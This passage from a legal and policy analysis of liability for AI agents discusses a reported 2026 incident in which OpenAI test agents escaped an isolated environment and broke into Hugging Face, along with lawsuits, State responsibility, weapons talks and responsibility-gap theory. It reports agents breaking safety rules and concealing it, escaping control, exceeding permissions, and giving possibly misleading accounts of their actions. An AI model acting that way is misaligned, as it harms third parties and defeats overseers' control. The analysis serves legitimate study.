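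### What the UN panel concluded for governance

The panel published its first thematic brief, which covered the incident, on 21 September 2026. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), gives two explanations. The "default interpretation" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The other, which worried the panel more, is that current training methods can give agents unintended goals, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and hide it. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

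The panel's main conclusion for governments was that the challenge is moving from AI models to AI agents. A failure at one company could spread across organisations and borders, and the panel suggested that States may have to treat AI safety as a question of "collective security", and not only of how companies govern themselves. It also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. It reviewed incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, which sectors such as aviation already use, as options, without recommending any.

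The brief contains little about compensation. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, quote a passage in which the panel calls civil liability an established way to place some of the costs of unsafe activity on those responsible. The panel adds that applying it to advanced AI raises hard questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to cover. Tucker and colleagues criticize the panel for sidelining corporate liability and treating the intrusion mainly as a fault in the model. They object to wording that presents the agents' activity as the cause of failures, because it draws attention away from the company that built and ran the agents.

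They are right about the emphasis. A government that read only the brief would learn a lot about how agents misbehave and little about who should be held liable. Their stronger claim, that the system "did exactly what it was built to do", is harder to accept because OpenAI had built a closed environment to keep the agents in. The panel also considered the company's role more than they acknowledge. In a passage they quote, it stated that the agents' behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment. They call corporate liability tried and tested, but no court had yet applied it to an agent that broke out of a test.

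### What legal consequences followed

Hugging Face did not sue, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, ruled out legal action "at this time", according to an AFP report in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. He wanted OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's users and a full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. A few days later Delangue described "good conversations" with OpenAI. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, read Delangue's answers as a hint that Hugging Face was too small to fight the largest AI companies in court. If so, the most obvious claimant had a reason not to sue that was unrelated to the strength of its claim.

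Public authorities moved faster. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI under state consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Fifteen state attorneys general, including Alabama's and Pennsylvania's, wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing and stop the tests until it could show they were safe.

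In late September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group's central argument: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The argument is persuasive partly because the word "agents" is ambiguous. In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another party, who is often bound by what the agent does, but software agents have no such status. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and that OpenAI calls the suit without merit.

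California filed the largest case on 16 November. The suit rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim about conduct that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the public at large (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants the court to stop the practices, restore money that people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His office argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments" (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major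 AI lab has identified.

These claims and investigations all rest on domestic law. The nuisance claim suits an agent's intrusion because the state can direct it at how OpenAI runs tests, without having to show that anyone chose this particular target. It helps Hugging Face less, which would depend on the part of the case that seeks to restore lost money.

Criminal liability looks less likely. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, wrote that the reported acts would probably fall under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a person had performed them, but no individual directed them. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raises the same question about both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had entered three organisations' systems during similar tests. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that a prosecutor would have to show at least recklessness, and that he did not expect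 a case to succeed. Mishcon de Reya suggests that releasing a dangerous system through carelessness or recklessness may not be an offence in Britain, where the main statute on computer misuse dates from 1990.

### Why fault was hard to judge

In an article that AFP quoted, the law professor Gabriel Weil wrote that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently, at least for now. An employer is normally liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. No settled rule of that kind covers software, so a claimant usually has to show that the company itself did something wrong.

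Srinivasan explains that a California statute, AB 316, prevents people from disclaiming responsibility by pointing to an AI system's autonomy. A defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or that the harm was unforeseeable, and these are the arguments that matter in OpenAI's case.

California alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The alert of 27 June supports the state's argument, since OpenAI had a warning and somebody decided to carry on. In OpenAI's defence, it described the environment as highly isolated, and the agents' escape depended on a flaw that nobody had reported. A company also has to test dangerous abilities somehow if it wants to know about them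 before release. Anthropic's models did something similar, which helps OpenAI show that it was not unusually careless but also makes the next such incident easier to foresee. Calo told AFP that proof of foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

The dispute is therefore about how careful OpenAI was. Whether another company trained the model or granted the access is not in question. In the purchasing case, the supplier would have to address that question first, and then ask how careful each company was.

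When a chain of companies is involved, the choice between the panel's two explanations can also determine who is to blame. OpenAI is to blame for the Hugging Face intrusion whether weak security or the training explains it. In the purchasing case, weak limits on the agent's access would point to the deployer in State B, while a goal learned in training would point to the developer in State C. Each could hire experts to blame the other, and the supplier would need to understand the agent's inner workings well enough to choose between them, unless the law let it recover its losses from either.

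Evidence would also be harder to get. California can subpoena a company within its reach, yet it still complains that OpenAI supplied little beyond public information and redacted messages. A private supplier in State D would have to seek logs from State B, test results from State C and instructions from State A, under three sets of court rules.

It might also find no equivalent of the 27 June alert. Because OpenAI monitored its system, California had a date, a warning and a decision to examine. If the deployer in State B never monitored its agent, there would be no warning, and the deployer would fare better under a rule that depends on what the company knew than a company that had monitored its agent. A drafter who wants to keep a fault rule can prevent this by making monitoring itself a duty, so that the lack of an alert becomes evidence against a company that should have had one.

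## When the agent acts for a State

In the purchasing case, companies ran the agent, and the four States only had to decide whether to do anything about it. But ministries, police forces and armies also run agents. The UNESCO, General Assembly, OECD and Council of Europe texts leave open when an agent's act counts as the act of a State, so the general law of State responsibility applies. The standard statement of that law is the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only took note of them. But the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, has treated several of them, including Articles 4 and 8, as customary law.

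Under Article 2, a State is responsible if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The article does not mention intention or negligence, which matter only if the particular obligation depends on them.

### Agents that a ministry runs

Suppose a trade ministry in State A tells an agent to prepare for talks with State D and to use only public sources. The agent finds a password in a leaked file, logs in to the server at State D's embassy and copies the embassy's negotiating papers.

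Article 4 attributes to a State the conduct of its organs, whatever their function or rank. A ministry is an organ, and running the agent is the ministry's conduct, like sending a letter or flying a drone, so attribution does not depend on whether software can act. When an Indian missile landed in Pakistan by accident in March 2022, India blamed a technical malfunction but did not deny responsibility for the missile.

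The instruction to use public sources does not help State A. Under Article 7, the conduct of an organ acting in its official capacity remains the State's even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The agent's conduct would still be attributable to State A if its lawyers objected that the Commission had human officials in mind and that software is neither an organ nor a person. If the agent is equipment, the ministry used it, and Article 4 is enough to attribute the conduct to the State. If it is more than equipment, the nearest comparison is a disobedient official, whose conduct Article 7 covers.

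Legal writers disagree on whether an AI agent's acts are attributable to the State that deploys it. Just Security states that the actions of AI agents "are not directly attributable to a state". *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about agents built to obey treaties, would attribute such agents' acts to the deploying State through an "evolutive reading" of the 2001 articles, which adapts old words to new circumstances. Just Security's statement is too broad for a ministry's own agent, because the conduct to attribute is the ministry's. *Treaty-Following AI* reaches the better result, though perhaps with more reinterpretation than it needs. Still, if an obligation forbids a specific act, State A could argue that its act was running the software, which was lawful, and that the intrusion was only a consequence.

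### Agents that a private firm runs

The case is much harder if the ministry hires a consultancy that runs the agent on its own servers. The consultancy is not an organ of the State. Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company with a statutory power to decide visa applications, but writing briefing papers is not an exercise of governmental authority.

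That leaves Article 8, which attributes the conduct of "a person or group of persons" to a State if they are in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ decided how much control is enough. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, and had helped to choose their targets. Even so, the Court did not attribute the contras' violations to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations happened.

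In 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica massacre, the Court confirmed the test and specified that the State's instructions or effective control must relate to each operation in which violations occurred, not to the group's activities in general. The Court declined to use the looser test of "overall control" that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had applied to organised armed groups in 1999.

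To use Article 8, State D would have to identify the operation and show that State A gave instructions for it or effectively controlled it. Paying the consultancy and choosing the topic would not be enough. The Court developed the effective control test for armed groups, whose raids are usually separate events with separate orders. An agent's run has no natural divisions, so the operation is harder to identify. If the operation is the whole two-day run, an official who set the goal, watched the log and could stop the agent at any time arguably controlled it. If the operation is only the login to the embassy's server, nobody at the ministry controlled it or even knew of it.

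Under the Commission's commentary, a State that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally accept the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. But if they acted under the State's effective control, their conduct is attributable to it even if they ignored a particular instruction. In doubtful cases, the Commission suggests asking whether the act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Copying an embassy's papers while preparing for talks, for example, could fit either description.

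State A is therefore responsible for the theft if its civil servants ran the agent, but probably not if a contractor did. This gives a ministry a reason to outsource its riskiest agents. The Council of Europe convention would reduce that incentive for its Parties, because it also covers private actors working on behalf of public authorities.

The ICJ also recognises a narrow route by which a group counts as a State organ even if national law gives it no such status. The group must act in "complete dependence" on the State and be "merely the instrument" of it. The Court was writing about armed men, whose ability to make decisions was never in doubt. It could still call them an instrument because it was using the word to settle who was responsible for them, not to describe their nature. Legal texts can call AI a tool in the same sense, without implying that it is unable to act on its own.

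Under Article 11, a State can also take on responsibility afterwards, by acknowledging the conduct and adopting it as its own. In 1979 militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran. The ICJ did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, but it held that the continued occupation became an act of the State once Iran's leaders had approved it and decided to maintain it. A minister in State A who publicly defended the copying of the embassy's papers might make State A responsible in the same way, but one who quietly read the papers might not.

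### Obligations that depend on intent or knowledge

Once the conduct is attributable, State D has to show a breach. This is easy for the embassy's papers, because the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) makes an embassy's archives inviolable regardless of intent.

State A might plead force majeure, since nobody foresaw the login. Article 23 of the 2001 articles excuses a State only if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply. The excuse is not available if the State's own conduct contributed to the situation or if it had accepted the risk. A ministry that connected an agent to the internet, with the means to log in to other people's systems, would struggle to satisfy any of these conditions. Just Security writes that State responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms, which is true of duties to take care, but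 this obligation is stricter.

Other obligations depend on a state of mind. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a protected group. Under Article 16, a State that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible only if it knows the circumstances, so a State that lends an agent to an ally may not be responsible for a use it did not know about. A court would look for intent or knowledge in the people who set the agent's goal, or in officials who saw the results and let it continue. If it found no intent to destroy the group, killing its members would not be genocide. The killings could still violate the right to life or the law of armed conflict, so the State would probably still bear some responsibility.

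### Harm that comes from a State's territory

Even when an agent's act is not attributable to a State, the State may have broken a duty of its own. The classic case is *Corfu Channel* (1949), in which British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ did not establish who had laid them. It held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and did not warn the ships. The Court said that every State has an obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States.

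This is a duty of due diligence, so a State must make a reasonable effort but need not guarantee the result. In the purchasing case, State D would have to show that State B, where the deployer is based, knew or should have known of the danger, was able to act, and did too little. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a river, the ICJ held that a State must adopt suitable rules, enforce them, and supervise public and private operators. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea added in 2011 that the standard can rise with new scientific knowledge and with the risk of the activity.

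These cases apply fairly well to AI agents. The UN scientific panel's reports have made it difficult for a government to argue in late 2026 that it had never heard of agents breaking into other companies' systems. This general knowledge supports a duty to have rules and an inspectorate, but it is weaker evidence that State B should have stopped this particular agent.

In *Corfu Channel*, the Court also allowed a victim State to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, because it cannot investigate on another State's territory. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, so the Court inferred that it must have noticed the minelaying. State D could make a similar argument if State B required deployers to report suspicious activity and had received such a report in this case.

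It is less certain that the duty applies online at all. In 2021 the United Kingdom said that State practice did not yet establish a specific customary rule of due diligence in cyberspace. Governments have agreed in the UN that States should not knowingly allow wrongful acts online from their territory, but only as a voluntary norm. This is probably why Just Security writes that the duty "arguably" exists.

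### Human control in the weapons talks

The talks on autonomous weapons are the forum where States have argued longest about how to describe human control of machines. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the first mandate for the talks to 2013. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done the detailed work since 2017.

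In 2019 the States agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology. Like UNESCO's paragraph 68, the principle on responsibility excludes the machine but does not specify which person is responsible.

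The legal basis for holding the State itself responsible is fairly secure. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. Individual guilt is less certain, because a commander who could not foresee an unlawful strike may lack the intent or knowledge that most war crimes require. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the Group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said some want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps, since the law of armed conflict binds States and individuals, not machines.

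The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. This description attributes all three actions to the machine. States agreed to it while insisting that people answer for the weapon, so a legal text can keep responsibility with humans without playing down what a system does.

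The word "capable" is important too. In a United Nations transcript (automatic and unofficial, like the others from these meetings), the chair recorded that the description does not depend on the purpose for which the system was designed. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a weapon out of paragraph 25 by advertising it as something else. But EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network of sensors and software, the combination that picks a target may change from one attack to the next, so lawyers cannot always determine in advance what the "system" is. An agent that calls on other companies' software raises the same difficulty.

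The chair also distinguished two ways of choosing targets. Personnel may pick a specific group themselves, such as a particular formation, or they may name a category and leave the system to decide which objects belong to it. The system selects the targets only in the second case. This distinction is more precise than anything in the civilian texts about human decisions.

Human control was harder to agree on. The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the end of the September session, the phrase had become "control and human judgment". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new phrase because the text clarifies that humans exercise the control. That clarification is necessary because "human"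 describes only the judgment in the new phrase. Without the clarification, a State could argue that a limit built into the software counts as control.

Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it read the phrase as setting no new legal standard, not requiring constant direct control, and allowing autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. A week later, Russia told a preparatory meeting that States should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The States have therefore agreed on a phrase but not on whether an officer who approved a mission six hours ago is still in control of it.

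On 3 September, the chair removed a paragraph containing rules on manufacturing from the draft report because some delegations thought "shall" implied a treaty and "should" might weaken existing obligations (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript). Austria regretted the loss of those rules. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had asked States to keep the draft's prohibitions, including that paragraph. Without it, the report contains less about those who make and sell autonomous weapons, although it still covers legal reviews and risk measures before use.

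The other change was to a requirement that people understand how a weapon will work. The chair thought actual understanding was difficult to ensure, so the text now requires only that the weapon's use and expected effects *can* be understood. This is better wording for a drafter than "are understood" in UNESCO's paragraph 26.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the Group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. However, the Review Conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. Campaigners counted 98 States that supported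 a binding instrument or were open to one. The Group instead has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and States will decide only at the end whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate and repeated its call for "meaningful human control", a stronger phrase than the one in the Group's report.

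### Agents that are not weapons

Paragraph 25 covers systems that kill, so it does not apply to the trade ministry's agent or to an agent that shuts down a foreign bank. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published a broader study on 5 November 2026, *Agentic AI and International Security* (Lopez Conte, 2026). It examines what agents can do, the risks they pose to international peace and security, and how governance could strengthen the safeguards.

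Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *From intelligence to agency* (2025) describes AI agents as making decisions based on "internal goals", without direct human instruction at every step. This makes Article 8 harder to apply, because it depends on instructions or control. A State may instruct a firm's agent to reach a goal and leave all the steps to the agent. The better the agent works alone, the less evidence there will be that the State controlled the operation that did the harm. But Article 4 applies to a ministry's own agent, however little anyone supervised it.

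The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI warns that agents interacting at scale may behave in ways that are hard to predict and control. This is especially dangerous when States retaliate. Under Article 49 of the 2001 articles, a State may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts of pressure, only against a State responsible for a wrongful act. If it misattributes the act and retaliates against the wrong State, it commits a wrongful act itself. Suppose State D's defensive agent disables the servers of State A's trade ministry within minutes of the embassy intrusion, and investigators later find that the consultancy ran the intruding agent without State A's effective control. State D would then be responsible for an attack on State A, because State D's own ministry ran the defensive agent.

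## Judging whether responsibility lands on the wrong party

In the purchasing case, a manufacturer told an AI agent to cut its costs, and the agent broke into a supplier's computer system. The simplest rule would hold the manufacturer responsible, because people answer for the tools they use. That is fair for a drill, because the user decides where the hole goes and knows roughly what the drill will do. But the manufacturer did not choose the intrusion and had no particular reason to expect it. The objection to treating AI as a tool is that it keeps users responsible even when they lack the control and foresight that justified holding them responsible.

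None of the international texts contains this rule, but a court that has to decide what "role" means in the UNESCO or OECD text may well start with whoever gave the agent its task.

A law on AI agents can fail by holding nobody responsible, which leaves the victim unpaid and gives companies no financial reason to take care. It can also fail by holding the wrong party responsible, so that someone who could not have prevented the harm pays for it while the company that could have prevented it pays nothing. Fixing the first problem can cause the second, because a clause requiring that somebody always be held responsible encourages courts to pick whoever they can find.

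### The responsibility gap argument

The philosophical argument that nobody may be responsible comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, where control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The operating manual for an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. If someone burns down their house while using a candle normally, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

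Matthias then considers machines that learn while they work. An adaptive lift in an office tower changes its own settings to suit the traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. The delay was not a defect in the usual sense either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Nobody had enough control to be responsible, so society must either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

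Unlike the lift, most current agents use a model that the developer fixes before release and that does not retrain itself on each customer's work. The argument still applies to them in part, because an agent that can write its own commands and run them on any system it can reach also has no complete manual.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow finds no satisfactory defendant in this case, because the designers built the aircraft to make its own decisions, the commanding officer did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because someone must be able to answer for deaths in war.

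Sparrow's argument depends on a strong kind of autonomy, in which a machine acts for ends that are in some sense its own. He accepts that a missile that merely finds its own way to a target raises no new ethical question. The purchasing agent falls between such a machine and the missile. It chose a method nobody had suggested, but it was still working to save the manufacturer money, so its independence is a weak reason to release the companies behind it from responsibility.

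### Is the gap real?

Lawyers tend to be less troubled by the gap than philosophers, partly because the law rarely requires a defendant to have foreseen the exact accident. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, reports an argument that courts can treat agents' failures to follow human intentions as a foreseeable class, even if nobody could predict a particular one. Yao agrees that this helps to establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not settle how to divide fault among several companies. *AI Agents & Liability*, a position paper, goes further and proposes using existing research on autonomy, complexity and adaptability to list foreseeable harms and the reasonable steps a developer could take against them.

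Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI largely fits traditional liability law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch finds distinctive problems only in complex systems and in systems that benefit third parties, and recommends targeted refinements instead of an overhaul. But the first category includes an agent built on one company's model, run by a second and connected to the software of several others, since such an agent is about as complex as products get.

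Matthias also mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which for a drafter is the weakest step in the argument. It may be unjust to blame a lift manufacturer for a delay it could not predict, but it is not obviously unjust to make the manufacturer pay for the delay as a cost of selling lifts that learn. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". On that reasoning, Google is liable because its business produced the words, whether or not anyone there foresaw them.

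People can also close the responsibility gap in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every act in a war, but suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for a machine's actions beforehand, which they call "blank check" responsibility. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act also assigns responsibility in advance. According to interface, it moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy.

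Both methods ensure that somebody is held responsible, but whether the result is fair depends on what that party can do about the risk. A general who accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does can refuse to deploy it. A junior official whose job description makes them "responsible for the agent" may have no such power. The British rule is easier to defend because the manufacturer, unlike a passenger, can change how the car drives.

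### Actors, tools and excuses

Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent is "an *actor* in society with certain skills" rather than a mere tool. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through an online labour platform to register the company and run the meetings. Perhaps nobody is guilty under criminal law, because the user never intended a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the hired workers may not know what they are part of.

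Krook examines five scenarios and counts 20 outcomes, one for each party in each scenario. The party is clearly liable in one, liable depending on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and not liable in nine. Counting by party makes the responsibility gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine outcomes without liability concern the agent itself, which current law cannot convict, and in every scenario at least one human could be guilty if they knew enough. The pyramid scheme is the most convincing example of a gap, but only for crimes that require a guilty mind. The people who lost money could still bring a civil claim.

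Inria considers agentic AI a tool, on the assumption that people set an agent's goals and limits and can still override it. But it also says that sufficiently robust technical controls are still limited, and it is not confident that they will improve as fast as agents' capabilities. If an agent is a tool only while people can control it, some agents may already no longer qualify.

Krook and Inria use different terms in their papers but make similar demands. Krook calls the agent an actor, but would still make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers liable for public harm and systemic risks. Inria asks for clear rules on liability between developers, deployers and users.

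Salvaggio's complaint about definitions of AI is part of a wider worry that describing AI as an agent lets its makers escape responsibility. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) is a good example of what these critics fear. It applies promise theory, a method for describing systems whose parts make their own decisions. The theory's "Downstream Principle" places responsibility on whoever receives and acts on an offer, because the receiver could have refused. Since the model only offers text, Burgess assigns the agent's owner "ultimate responsibility" for acting on it, and the end user final responsibility for using the whole chain of services. Burgess allows that negligence could shift the balance, and that providers remain responsible for serious bugs.

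In the purchasing case, this reasoning would place responsibility mainly on the deployer and the manufacturer rather than the developer. But to refuse a bad command, the deployer has to recognise it among thousands of good ones, and the developer may know far more about which bad ones to expect. Burgess also relies on terms and conditions, which move the risk of using a tool to the user, but the supplier never agreed to any.

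Developers can just as easily use the word "tool" to avoid responsibility. Krook notes that commentators who called generative AI a tool did so to argue that the harm depends on the user. Research ICT Africa's *Determining responsibility for agentic AI* warns that this leaves users to bear the costs while developers avoid both technical accountability and legal liability. It calls for liability law to hold developers responsible for technology they profit from.

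### Yao's three kinds of use

Yao classifies each harmful step by how the person's plan relates to what the agent did, and so avoids choosing between "tool" and "actor". The classification has three main types, and the second, joint planning, takes two forms.

| Type of use | Who decides | Comparable law | Who is likely to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The user controls each step | Product defects and warnings | The user, or the maker if the product is defective |
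| Joint planning, agent acts | The user sets the goal and the agent picks the means | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user approved the means |
| Joint planning, person acts | The agent recommends and the person carries it out | Professional negligence | The person, or the developer if it hid the uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it | Employees who abandon their work | The developer |

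Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay that amount, but eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao classes this as joint planning, because the sponsorship was a means to the goal Heyneman had set. A request for meetings does not authorise a five-figure payment, so the developer or deployer may have to answer for building an agent that could agree to one without asking.

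Autonomous drift is different because the agent's goal changes. Yao's example, based on litigation against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm. Yao borrows from employment law, under which an employer is liable for a delivery driver who takes a short detour but not for one who abandons the route for a private trip. By analogy, the user is not responsible for an agent that has abandoned the user's goal, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

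To classify a step, Yao would have a court put four questions to the agent's log:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of stated subgoals or commands connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary, for instance by affecting a third party or doing something irreversible, without confirmation?

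In the purchasing case, the manufacturer set a goal, and the agent's search for savings led it to the supplier's system. The agent entered without having or requesting permission. If the log confirms this, the intrusion counts as joint planning. Unless the manufacturer had knowingly given the agent very broad powers, it would probably not be liable for the intrusion, and the claim would be against the deployer or the developer.

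The legal comparisons support only half of this result. When a client is not liable for a contractor's methods, the contractor is, and a driver on a private trip is personally liable for the crash. An AI agent cannot be sued in their place. Yao makes the developer or deployer the defendant instead, which is sensible but is a policy choice that does not follow from contractor law. Product liability may not help the supplier either, because in many countries it does not cover a company's purely financial losses.

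The commands and permissions in a log are fairly solid evidence, but stated subgoals, like the PocketOS agent's account of the deletion it carried out, may not show why the agent acted. Yao deals better with missing logs, since a court could draw conclusions against a company that controlled the logging and kept poor records, or make that company prove its case.

### When a text names nobody

Yao's scheme places much of the liability on model developers, the group for which Rossini found the widest gaps in the present law. Krook's account of criminal law helps explain these gaps. A developer rarely intends the crime, and common-law courts are reluctant to punish a failure to act. The developer can also blame a user who tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards or, if agents from several companies took part, argue that it could not have foreseen how they would interact.

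The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal. Recent incidents have widened the debate to harm that systems cause during testing, before a company has sold anything. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts warn that the law may not cover rogue agents. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) takes a similar view of current law but thinks three changes would make AI companies responsible for what their systems do.

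Responsibility is harder to assign when no identifiable person runs the agent. P.A. Lopez, founder of the AI Rights Institute, thinks the Hugging Face case shows that corporate liability can work, but adds that such liability does not cover agents with no owner (*The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, 2026). In a scenario Krook describes, an anonymous user starts an agent on a freely available model, with no account and no logs, and the agent keeps running with its own cryptocurrency wallet. The police may be able to identify only the people the agent hired. Krook observes that the police would then have a strong incentive to find a way of holding those people responsible, which would shift responsibility from no one to the wrong party.

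To check for the first fault, that the text holds nobody responsible, a drafter can assume that every party took reasonable care and that none foresaw the AI system's act. If the victim then has no claim against anybody, the text has this fault. The drafters may have intended that outcome. Matthias points out that society already pays for some blameless accidents collectively, through taxes and insurance. But the outcome should not be the result of an oversight.

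### Who could have prevented the harm at least cost?

To check for the second fault, a drafter can ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The idea comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that accident law should place losses on that party, giving it a reason to prevent them. Axios makes the same point about AI companies, which have more reason to test for risks and build protections before release if they will have to pay for the harm.

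Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent in the purchasing case had a 10% chance of causing the 2 million euro loss. The expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by the amount, was 200,000 euros. The user company could have reduced the chance by paying staff to watch the agent, the deployer by blocking logins to outside systems, and the developer by training the model not to attempt such logins.

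| Who acts | Cost of acting | Chance of the loss afterwards | Expected loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | €300,000 | 9% | €20,000 | −€280,000 |
| Deployer | €50,000 | 4% | €120,000 | €70,000 |
| Developer | €80,000 | 2% | €160,000 | €80,000 |

A rule that made the user pay would put responsibility on the wrong party. The user would have to spend 300,000 euros to avoid an expected loss of 20,000, so a sensible user would do nothing, and the supplier would be no safer.

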